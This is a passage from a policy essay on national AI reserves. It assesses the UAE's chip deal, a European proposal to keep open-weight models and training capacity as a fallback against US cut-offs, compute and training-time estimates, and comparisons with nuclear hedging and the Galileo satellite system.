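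| New chips for G42 | The Commerce Department | At once for new deliveries | Chips already installed |
| Downloaded model weights | Nobody abroad | – | The models themselves |

A reactor like those at Barakah needs new fuel only about every 18 months, and the UAE has signed fuel contracts with companies in several countries. If a supplier cut it off, the UAE would have time to negotiate or find another. The June 2026 order against Anthropic left customers no such time, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that those customers also had no contractual remedy.

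The UAE has since become more dependent on hosted models. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi made agreements with OpenAI covering government services and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reported that the agreements also involve the state investor Mubadala. If officials come to rely on these systems to issue permits, losing them would do more damage than losing Fable did, unless the government keeps a substitute ready.

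### Is it a good bargain?

The best argument for the UAE's approach is that the country could get a large amount of computing power quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts could support the equivalent of 253,000 H100 chips. The abandoned Framework for AI Diffusion would have capped the UAE at about 50,000 until the end of 2027, not counting chips in data centres run by vetted companies. No country of the UAE's size could build anything comparable with its own technology. Chatham House argues that a data centre on home soil gives a country some added sovereignty even if foreign companies build it.

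But most of those chips will work for American companies, so their number is a poor measure of the computing power the UAE could use by itself. The partnership also didn't protect the UAE in June 2026, when it and every other foreign country lost access to Anthropic's newest models. The UAE could still use OpenAI's existing models, but so could countries that had made no promises to the United States.

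The main argument against the bargain is that it makes the UAE dependent on American licences. That dependence is riskier because G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers at the start, while the American chips arrive in instalments that a later administration could stop. The nuclear bargain had a similar problem, since the UAE's renunciation became binding in 2009 and Washington offered a neighbour better terms 17 years later.

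Defenders can reply that the alternatives are not very independent either. Japan and South Korea also need Nvidia's chips, and Huawei's are weaker and in short supply. The United States would also lose from a cut-off, because its companies want the Gulf's cheap electricity and its government wants to keep China out. Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers their greatest leverage in AI. This leverage should make Washington hesitate to cut off the UAE, but it would not help much once Washington had ordered a cut-off, because American operators would have to obey.

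As a fallback, the UAE could rely only on the chips that G42 holds and can run without American staff. If Nvidia has delivered all 35,000 chips that the US Commerce Department approved in November 2025, G42 has three and a half times as many as South Korea plans to buy for its frontier project, though South Korea's would be a newer type.

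## The proposal for European AI latency, and how fast a reserve could be used

The UAE accepted American conditions in return for more computing power. A month before the June 2026 cut-off, Ward-Jackson and McBride proposed that European countries keep using American AI but prepare a substitute in case they lose it. How soon a substitute could help depends on what Europe prepares in advance. Installing a model that someone else has trained could take days, while training a new one could take most of a year.

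### What Ward-Jackson and McBride propose

Ward-Jackson and McBride reject two other strategies. One is to build a complete set of European digital technology, which they say would cost about $300 billion and take a decade. The other, which they associate with the economist Luis Garicano, is to buy the best foreign AI and concentrate on using it well. They agree with Garicano about the economics but object that Europe would have nothing to fall back on.

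They don't want to wait for the whole continent to agree, so they suggest a coalition of willing countries. Each member would need a national centre of expertise in open models. France could use Mistral, an AI company, and Germany its Sovereign Tech Agency, which is good at maintaining software. Britain could enlarge its Incubator for AI or its AI Security Institute. The coalition would then take on five tasks:

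- run a permanent programme to distil, fine-tune and repeatedly adapt leading open-weight models
- pay for shared datasets and enough computing power to do serious training in Europe
- develop experts in every stage of building a model, and get them to work together
- buy some open-source AI for government use and practise switching between suppliers
- agree in advance on what counts as a crisis and when to start building

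Distillation would give the coalition smaller models that keep much of a larger model's ability but need fewer chips. The proposal's example of adapting existing models is SEA-LION, a Singaporean state programme that builds on models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

The fifth task is based on the military idea of surge capacity, in which factories switch to wartime production when a government orders it. In a crisis, the coalition would expand its programme or build a full general-purpose model. Ward-Jackson and McBride say the coalition would need an equivalent of Article 5, the NATO clause under which an attack on one ally counts as an attack on all.

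The proposal for European AI latency sets no deadline, budget or number of chips, and it doesn't define "good enough". Anyone judging whether it would work has to supply these details.

### What Europe has to start with

Mistral is Europe's closest equivalent to a leading American AI developer. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model trained from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. But in August 2026 every European model on the Artificial Analysis index scored below South Korea's Motif 3.

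Europe also has large public supercomputers. JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has about 5,400. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a Swiss public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The largest version took about 6 × 10^24 operations to train, or about 6% of 10^26.

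The European Union's plans are much bigger. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and start four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. They put a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at about 550,000 chips. The European Commission also wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. CFG, the think tank behind *Beyond the binary*, warns that this will require the EU to deal with slow permits, a shortage of finance and the design of its energy market.

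Europe therefore has both the computers and the people to build models. Ward-Jackson and McBride's coalition would have to add an agreement to use both in an emergency. At present scientists compete for time on JUPITER and Isambard-AI, and Mistral needs its chips for paying customers.

### Three kinds of reserve

Ward-Jackson and McBride treat deploying open-weight models and building new ones as parts of the same plan, but the two need very different preparations. The costs below follow Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates. The times are rough and assume that a government has everything in the second column before the crisis starts.

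| Reserve | What must be ready | Time to use it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored open-weight model | A copy of the weights, chips to run it, tested connections to users' software | Days | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Adapted open-weight model | The same, plus data, tests and engineers | Weeks | Up to $10 million more per model |
| New model | A training cluster, much more data, a research team | Months or more | Hundreds of millions of dollars |

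Storing a model is much easier than running it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model in memory takes 35 of them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for each running copy. A government with 10,000 chips could run about 156 copies, with none left for training.

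Many organisations avoid this problem by using open-weight models through a cloud company, but that does not help much in a cut-off, because a government can order the cloud company to stop serving them too. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend keeping the weights on domestic machines with enough chips to serve the most important users. New open models could also become harder to get. In July 2026 there were reports that the American government might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. Mozilla reported that by September the government had debated a ban and decided against it.

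A hospital or ministry can lose a hosted model within hours. Replacing it would take much longer if staff had never tried, because they would have to reconnect software, rewrite instructions and check the new model's answers. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest testing the switch regularly, which is close to Ward-Jackson and McBride's fourth task. They point out that the United States follows similar advice. In a memorandum of June 2026, the president told American national security agencies to use AI from diverse suppliers and keep operational control over their systems.

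Adapting a model takes longer, mostly because engineers need weeks to collect the text, correct mistakes and test the result. The computing takes much less time. For example, training an open model with 50 billion active parameters on another 100 billion tokens of legal and medical text would take 3 × 10^22 operations, at six operations per active parameter per token. 1,000 H100s could finish this in about 21 hours.

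### How long would a new model take?

The time to train a model is the number of operations it needs, divided by the number the chips can do each second:

time = C / (N × s × u)

C is the total number of operations, N is the number of chips, s is the top speed of each chip and u is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and 40 percent is a reasonable value for u. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 100,000 chips about 29 days and 10,000 chips about 290 days.

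Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. If the number of operations falls to a sixth in a year, 10,000 chips could match a year-old model in about 48 days. The same calculation for real and planned European machines gives the following times:

| Machine | Chips | 10^26 operations | Matching a year-old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 29 days | 5 days |
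| JUPITER | 24,000 | 120 days | 20 days |
| Example above | 10,000 | 290 days | 48 days |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 530 days | 90 days |
| Chips used for Mistral Large 3 | 3,000 | 960 days | 160 days |

(A gigafactory would probably have newer chips and be faster than this.)

The figure of 10^26 operations comes from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, gives data on how its models had improved over time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations. Those models would therefore not have been covered by the controls on model weights in the Framework for AI Diffusion.

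However, the strongest models may have needed more. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov commented there that "most" does not rule out Fable and Mythos having exceeded 10^26, and considered a case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26. In that case, 10,000 chips would need about 145 days to match Fable 5 a year later, even with the sixfold improvement.

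The sixfold figure is less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They assumed that a model's score depends on its training operations F like this:

score = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much the score rises with extra computing, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained in several sizes with the same methods. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

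The 48-day figure is a middle estimate, and it depends heavily on the choice of Llama family. The first two families give factors of about five and four, and the third gives about 20. Ho and colleagues put the range at 1 to 50, which would mean 290 days to six days for the 10,000 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an older estimate that the computing needed halves every eight months, which would give about 100 days.

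### What the 48 days leave out

Like most published breakout times for nuclear programmes, the 48 days covers only the step that outsiders can calculate most easily.

Developers run many experiments before they start the main training run, and some main runs fail. Renting 10,000 H100s for 290 days at $2 to $4 per chip per hour would cost roughly $140 million to $280 million. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that paid for serving customers, but a single run could still be a small share of a leading developer's budget. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes its loss curves in a rare move, revealing three powerful internal models") reports Kaplan's view that computing is still perhaps the most important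 resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Anthropic's figures suggest that a lot depends on this stage. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but their scores on the company's capability index were about 130, 133 and 140. According to 机器之心, Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning. A European team could own enough chips and still lack a comparable set of environments.

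It might also lack the methods, because the factor of six describes what leading developers achieved, often with unpublished techniques. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that many techniques help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this, so they assumed the improvement is the same at every size. A cluster of 10,000 chips is large enough to get some of the benefit, but a team on a smaller machine should expect less than a sixfold saving.

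The formula also omits the cost of staff. Woodward and Rogoyski report that research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model. A coalition cannot hire such a team during a crisis, which is a good argument for Ward-Jackson and McBride's third task.

### How far behind a stored model would be

If Europe relies on stored weights instead, the reserve's quality depends on the best open-weight models. In a preliminary assessment, UK AISI and US CAISI (2026) rated Kimi K3 "significantly below" the best closed models at hacking but did not give the gap in months.

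Other comparisons measure the gap by how long ago a closed model first did as well. In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for the open models AISI had tested before Kimi K3. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry made a similar comparison for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that comparison in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

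The gap in general ability is smaller. Mozilla cites an average of about four months from Epoch AI's data. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

| Comparison | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4–7 months |
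| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | General | Average | About 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days |

A government that avoided Chinese models would have to accept a reserve about three months older. The gap also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later.

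These comparisons leave out models that developers have not released. The omission hardly matters to a hospital that wants its old service back, since it never had those models. It matters more to a defence ministry, because a hostile state's unreleased models could be better than any on the list.

A model three or four months behind is almost certainly good enough for most office work. Mozilla found that either an open or a closed model could do tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Finding software flaws before an attacker does is harder, because the attacker may have the better model. The Americans restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking ability, so Europe's fallback is weakest in the area where Europe is most likely to lose access to American models.

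### When training would be worth it

A newly trained model would have to compete with the stored one. Suppose a cut-off lasts a long time, the stored model starts three months behind, and nobody publishes new open weights. The stored model then falls one month further behind every month. A team with 10,000 chips can aim to match an old closed model, which is quick, or a recent one, which takes longer. With the same assumptions as before, and a steady sixfold improvement each year, the results are:

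| Age of the closed model to match | Training time | Distance behind when finished | Stored model's distance by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 48 days | 14 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 118 days | 10 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 185 days | 9 months | 9 months |
| Just released | 290 days | 10 months | 13 months |

The team would need about six months just to equal the stored model, even if it knew all the leading developers' methods. If Chinese companies kept publishing new weights, the team would probably never catch up. Training from scratch on this scale is therefore insurance against a long cut-off that coincides with the end of open releases. In a shorter cut-off, engineers would do better to improve the stored model.

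The planned gigafactories would change this, since 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a month. But training a leading model may take more operations than that by the time the gigafactories open.

This arithmetic supports the cheaper parts of Ward-Jackson and McBride's plan. Adapting open models and practising the switch, their first and fourth tasks, would have helped within days in June 2026, but the fastest run in the table would have finished a month after Fable returned.

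### Objections to the proposal

Chips lose value quickly because, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, faster and more efficient ones soon replace them. A reserve that a government buys only once will therefore fall behind. Old chips can still run the models they ran when new, but open models are growing. DeepSeek-R1, a leading open model of January 2025, had 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 had four times as many 18 months later. A cluster that could run 100 copies of DeepSeek-R1 might run about 25 of Kimi K3. Ward-Jackson and McBride do not discuss replacing the hardware, but their plan needs either a regular budget for new chips or smaller, distilled models that fit on the old ones.

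Europe also has to import its chips, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that even the gigafactories will depend on foreign ones. An American government trying to pressure Europe could restrict models and chips together. Europe could then keep running stored models for as long as its existing chips worked, but a plan to build a new cluster after the crisis began would fail. Ward-Jackson and McBride don't address this case directly. They argue more generally that technological interdependence is permanent and that Europe should aim to manage it rather than escape it. That is reasonable for a short cut-off of models alone, which is the kind that has happened.

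Agreeing on a trigger could be the hardest part politically. Ward-Jackson and McBride warn that Europe will be paralysed if it has not settled the thresholds beforehand. But NATO's Article 5 is a less automatic model than they imply. It leaves each ally to take the action it "deems necessary", and NATO has invoked it only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It is also unclear whether the June 2026 order would have qualified. It was a sudden export restriction, one of their examples of a crisis, but customers kept access to Anthropic's older models.

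The coalition could avoid some of this difficulty by using different triggers for different reserves. A ministry could switch to a model on its own servers as soon as its supplier failed, because it does not need its allies' permission. The coalition would need a joint decision only for a new training run, which would tie up shared chips for months.

Keeping capacity that nobody needs in normal times costs money. Ward-Jackson and McBride answer that these investments "are not idle reserves", because the same engineers would adapt models for European companies every day and smaller firms could compete for government contracts. The price of open models gives this some support. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated that the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A government that used open models for routine work could save money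 while practising for a cut-off.

But if companies and scientists are using all of a gigafactory's chips when a crisis comes, a government that wants 10,000 of those chips will have to take them from these users, probably when they have also lost their American models. When governments subsidise the gigafactories, they could write into the contracts who has to give up chips and how quickly.

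## Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

A government that has prepared can switch to a stored AI model within days, while even a threshold state would need months to build a bomb. The two reserves also age at different speeds, and outsiders can check one far more easily than the other. Some of these differences make AI hedging easier than nuclear hedging, and others make it less useful.

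### A moving target and a blurred line

The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and a copy of it would need the same amount today. Plutonium also keeps well. The plutonium that Japan separated decades ago would still work in a weapon, although it has become harder to handle because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years.

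A stored AI model keeps working too, but the models it would replace keep improving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has stayed that small only because Chinese companies kept releasing new models. A government that stored one of those models and stopped updating its reserve would soon be much further behind.

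People disagree about whether the gap between frontier systems and the next-best alternatives is widening. In May 2026, the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz wrote in *Build AI, Don't Block Access* that it was. A month later, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, he put a Chinese open-weight model only five to six months behind Anthropic's restricted models. AISI's hacking tests also suggest that the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026.

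Rapid advances in AI are a bigger problem for a defence ministry that has to match its rivals than for a tax office that only wants its old service back. The tax office benefits from this progress, because a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper to train. The cost of separating a kilogram of plutonium has not fallen nearly as fast.

A nuclear test also gives other governments a clear signal. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute recounts how American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles on paper filters after the first Soviet test in 1949. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more intelligence. The article argues that governments are unlikely to have a similar way to detect superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, and that they may recognise it only gradually.

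The line is even less clear for sub-frontier models, which are already in ordinary use. Many Korean workplaces run Chinese open-weight models, for example, and nobody treats this as a provocation. This makes an AI reserve much easier to maintain, because a ministry can run its reserve model every day and fix the faults, which a latent nuclear state can't do with a bomb.

The drawback is that the hedger has less to bargain with. Fuhrmann and Volpe both expect a latent state to do better if it can convince others that it will not build a bomb. A government can't offer much restraint over a model that its civil servants already use, so most of what these theories predict about restraint doesn't apply to AI.

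### What inspectors can check and what anyone can copy

IAEA inspectors can weigh plutonium, seal its containers and compare the results with a state's records. At Japan's reprocessing plants in 2025, the unexplained difference was 3.2 kilograms. But no agency certifies what a data centre trains, and a visitor could count the chips and read the electricity meter without learning whether the chips were training a new model or answering patients' questions.

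Researchers disagree about whether this can change. Hatz reports that many doubt inspectors could monitor fast-changing software as they monitor nuclear material, and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. But Baker, in a 2023 study that Hatz reviews, drew on the history of nuclear arms control to argue that the problem may be manageable, though only if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance.

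*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests using the hardware itself to back up promises between states, such as a leading state's guarantee that it would not develop technology that undermined other countries' nuclear deterrents. The paper concedes that weaker states might regret accepting such a guarantee, because by the time somebody developed a dangerous technology that no one had foreseen when writing it, they could be too far behind to respond. Under this arrangement, leading states would have to reassure everyone else, whereas IAEA safeguards mainly require states without nuclear weapons to reassure the others.

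The lack of inspection is mostly convenient for a middle power, which can build a reserve without opening its data centres to anyone. The lack becomes a problem when a supplier wants reassurance before selling more chips, as the United States did with the UAE. The conditions on G42's chips are the nearest thing to nuclear safeguards in the AI cases.

The two technologies differ even more in how easily they can be copied. Someone has to make plutonium, separate it and move it under guard. The 1.3 tonnes that Japan received from France in 2025 had to travel halfway round the world. Anyone with a one-gigabit internet connection could download the 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3 in a little over six hours. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Rebecca Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who wrote that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful AI model.

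An AI hedger's biggest advantage over a nuclear one is that models are easy to copy. Countries have typically taken about a decade to produce bomb material, whereas a country with no AI industry can download a good model overnight. But its rivals can download the same file, so the reserve can replace a lost service but gives the country no advantage over them. The country would also still need chips to run the model and the skill to build the next one.

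### Depending on the supplier

The nuclear comparison holds best for inputs. Japan needed American consent to reprocess much of its spent fuel, and South Korea is still asking for permission to enrich uranium. AI hedgers also depend on other countries. Moës, Lorente and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts*, describe the EU as starting from "structural dependence" in frontier AI. The Next Web's *GPUaaS is reinforcing the illusion of European AI sovereignty* (2026) points out that renting more computing power from European cloud companies does not solve this, because the chips are mostly foreign designs made in Asian factories. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

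Suppliers' control over nuclear material and AI chips changes differently over time. American rights over nuclear material can continue long after delivery. Under the UAE's nuclear agreement, for example, the United States can demand its material and equipment back. No published agreement gives it a similar right to recall AI chips. But chips go out of date within a few years, so their owner has to keep buying from the supplier, whereas Japan could keep its plutonium for decades without buying any more. A supplier would therefore find it harder to confiscate an AI reserve than a nuclear one, but easier to weaken it by refusing further sales.

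### Allies have no AI umbrella

Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States and are covered by its nuclear umbrella, but no treaty guarantees either country access to frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski call such access a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, regardless of alliances. Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* describes the most capable models after the June 2026 order as "a gated strategic resource", closed to some people because of where they live or which passport they hold.

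Narang's idea of insurance hedging fits AI only loosely. His insurance hedgers worry that an ally will break a promise, whereas a European government that stores an open-weight model worries about losing a commercial service that nobody promised to continue. If Washington cuts off the service, the government can complain that this is a poor way to treat an ally, but it can't point to a broken commitment.

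Washington also has less reason to offer a promise. It protects Japan partly because it doesn't want Japan to build a bomb. A European AI model would cost American companies some sales, which is a much smaller worry.

Ward-Jackson and McBride write that AI latency would provide "long-term resilience and deterrence". The resilience is plausible, but any deterrence would have to work differently from nuclear deterrence.

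A nuclear hedge deters through the harm an attacker would suffer if its target later built a bomb. An AI reserve threatens little harm, so it has to deter mainly by reducing what the supplier gains from cutting access. A customer with a good substitute can refuse if the supplier tries to force a concession. But a reserve would probably not have deterred the cut-off in June 2026, when the American government gave security reasons and did not ask allies for anything in return for restoring access.

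Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states negotiate access guarantees as part of a wider strategy. The UAE's nuclear agreement suggests that such a guarantee could specify the grounds on which the supplier may stop supply, a notice period and compensation. A notice period would be especially useful for hosted models, because even a few weeks would give hospitals time to move to a substitute. But the supplier would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security.

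### What scholars make of the analogy

Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology usually point out that both came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. Besides copying and inspection, the objections are that AI is advancing faster than nuclear technology did, that private companies lead its development, and that governments have never agreed on its dangers as they did on those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

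Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One analogy compares an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, to the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model. But a launch kills people directly, whereas any harm from a model comes later, through what users do with it. She still thinks the comparison is useful for showing the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

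*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's CISAC, warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous. The Modern War Institute article adds that the atomic bomb changed world politics almost at once, while general-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to spread. In their podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons.

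Most of this criticism concerns catastrophic risk or a race to superintelligence, so it doesn't weaken the idea of AI latency much. A government can worry about losing a supplier without believing that AI resembles a bomb. The point about electricity even supports Ward-Jackson and McBride's argument, since it suggests that a country gains more from using AI widely than from owning the best model.

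Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful even when the two things are not very alike. Nuclear history supplies concepts for thinking about strategy, examples of policies that failed, and precedents that make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One such failure was the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. A study Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals would object to AI rules that had the same effect.

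Hatz's argument is a good defence of using nuclear latency to find questions. Breakout time, for instance, prompts the questions of how long a European reserve would take to work and which steps a headline figure leaves out. Answering them requires facts about chips and models. But if a failed comparison also counts as a useful lesson, almost nothing could show that the analogy was a bad one, so the argument does not make Japan evidence that AI latency would succeed. Hatz also repeats a warning that history offers no direct counterfactuals and, in the nuclear case, only one example.

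### Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS

Satellite navigation may be a better precedent than nuclear weapons. The American military runs GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, a practice called selective availability. European governments decided to build their own system, Galileo, so they would not depend on a service another state could degrade or switch off. James Lewis's *Galileo and GPS* (2004), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes President Jacques Chirac's warning that Europe would otherwise become an "American vassal".

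Lewis thought there was no chance that the United States would shut off GPS for Europe. American officials agreed, so they suspected that the Europeans really wanted commercial advantage or some control over American military operations. They had several other objections:

- Galileo's planned signal overlapped with a new GPS military signal, so American forces could not jam Galileo in a war without jamming themselves.
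- Hostile armed forces might use Galileo, and China was one of its partners.
- European governments might make its use compulsory and shut out American companies.
- Europe would be paying for something the United States already provided instead of improving its weak armed forces.

In December 2001 Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote to his European counterparts, asking them to help keep Galileo away from the military signal. Lewis considers this a poor tactic, because most European defence ministries have little say over civilian projects. By 2003 the United States had accepted that it could not stop Galileo and began to focus on making the two systems compatible.

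Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo*, a column by one of the European participants, describes how European and American engineers argued over interference, at first using different mathematical conventions. Europe eventually dropped the disputed signal from its open service. In return, the United States agreed that its future civilian service would use a common signal design that the Europeans had favoured. The two sides signed the deal in June 2004.

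The *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (EUR-Lex, 2011) contains the kind of promise that AI customers lack. Neither side may "unduly disrupt or degrade" civilian signals, and neither may restrict access to its open services "except for reasons of national security". A side that wants to change its signals must notify the other, which then has three months to raise concerns. But because of the national security exception, Europe's real protection is having its own satellites, and a similar clause for AI would not have prevented the June 2026 order, which the government justified on national security grounds.

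Europe also benefited before it had launched any satellites. President Bill Clinton had committed the United States to ending selective availability by 2006, but he ended it in 2000. Lewis attributes this partly to pressure from commercial users and partly to fear that other countries would build rival systems. Galileo is therefore some evidence that a credible plan for a substitute can improve the supplier's terms, though we can't tell how much the plan contributed.

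When the deal was signed, the European Commission expected Galileo to cost €3.2 billion and start operating in 2008, with private investors paying two-thirds of the deployment costs, according to Times Higher Education's *GALILEO and GPS will navigate side by side* (2004). The private partnership later collapsed and the public paid instead. ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget* reports that French auditors put the cost at $11 billion. Services began in 2016, eight years late, according to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Says Galileo Should Try Harder*.

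The European Commission's *The EU budget enables an independent space and navigation policy for Europe* puts further EU spending on satellite navigation at €7 billion from 2014 to 2020. For 2021 to 2027, the European Commission (2018) proposed €9.7 billion for Galileo and EGNOS, a smaller system that improves the accuracy of satellite positioning.

Galileo did not end Europe's dependence on the United States either. Europe lost access to Russian rockets after the invasion of Ukraine, and its own new rocket was late, so in 2024 it launched four Galileo satellites on American rockets. An EU–US text on protecting classified information during these launches, available on the parliamentary database IPEX, calls cooperation between the two "indispensable".

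| | Japan's plutonium | Galileo | AI reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state could lose | American nuclear protection | GPS | American frontier models |
| Everyday use | Reactor fuel | Navigation, alongside GPS | Office work, if staff adopt it |
| Supplier's promise | Defence treaty | 2004 agreement, with a security exception | None |
| Upkeep | Secure storage | New satellites every decade or so | New models every few months, new chips every few years |

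Galileo resembles an AI reserve more than Japan's plutonium does, because people can use the satellite system every day without alarming anyone. Ordinary phones combine signals from Galileo and GPS, so their owners benefit from Galileo even while GPS is working, and they don't have to learn anything new if either fails. Offices that regularly use models from several suppliers would get some of the same protection.

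The Galileo precedent is weakest on cost and timing. Finding a position to within a few metres was as useful in 2016 as in 2008, so Galileo was still worth having when it arrived eight years late. A general-purpose AI model that arrived even two years late would be a poor substitute for the ones people had lost. Galileo is therefore a better argument for keeping open-weight models in everyday use than for a single large project to build a European model.

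## Whether hedging steadies or weakens tiered access to AI

A government that builds an AI reserve wants to protect itself from decisions in Washington or Beijing. If many governments build reserves, they may also change the system they are hedging against, in which a few states decide who can use the best AI. Hedging could help that system last by making it more tolerable, or it could gradually take customers and control away from the suppliers. Because the American cut-off of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, much of the evidence comes from nuclear history and from what governments have chosen to fund.

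### How hedging could steady the order

A country has a strong reason to stop using American AI altogether if a cut-off could disable its hospitals' software overnight. If it can switch to a stored open-weight model within days, it can keep using the better American models and treat a cut-off as a nuisance. Japan fits this argument, since it relied on American nuclear protection for decades while holding its own plutonium. But it also had many other reasons to stay in the alliance.

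A reserve also reduces what a supplier can gain by threatening a cut-off. Suppose American AI is worth V a year to a country, and its reserve could replace a share r of that value. The most the country should concede to keep its access is then

V × (1 − r)

If V is $10 billion and the reserve replaces 80 percent of it, the maximum falls from $10 billion to $2 billion. A supplier with less to gain should make fewer threats. But this works only against a supplier that wants a concession, and the US government did not want one in June 2026.

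A cheap fallback may also weaken the case for building an expensive rival. Anton Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) put the cost of a jointly built frontier model at about $500 billion over four years, while a stored open-weight model costs a country a few hundred million dollars at most. But South Korea followed its first, cheaper project with one costing $3.5 billion. The target for that project is still below the best American models, so it is not a full rival.

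Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that middle powers pool their money and talent in a shared open model "one or two steps behind the frontier". American companies would keep their lead, but competition from the shared model would make it harder for them to overcharge.

### How hedging could weaken it

Each hedge puts chips, engineers or published weights somewhere the United States does not fully control. The weights matter most because they accumulate. A government may want only insurance, but any model it publishes is permanently available to every other government.

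Chinese open-weight models make it easier for countries to abandon American ones. On 13 June 2026, the day after the American order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2. Lawfare called this the market's reply and noted that Z.ai advertised "borderless access". The release shows that a rival was ready to court the customers Washington had just cut off, but it isn't evidence that restrictions create rivals, because Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order. No country is known to have abandoned American models as a result.

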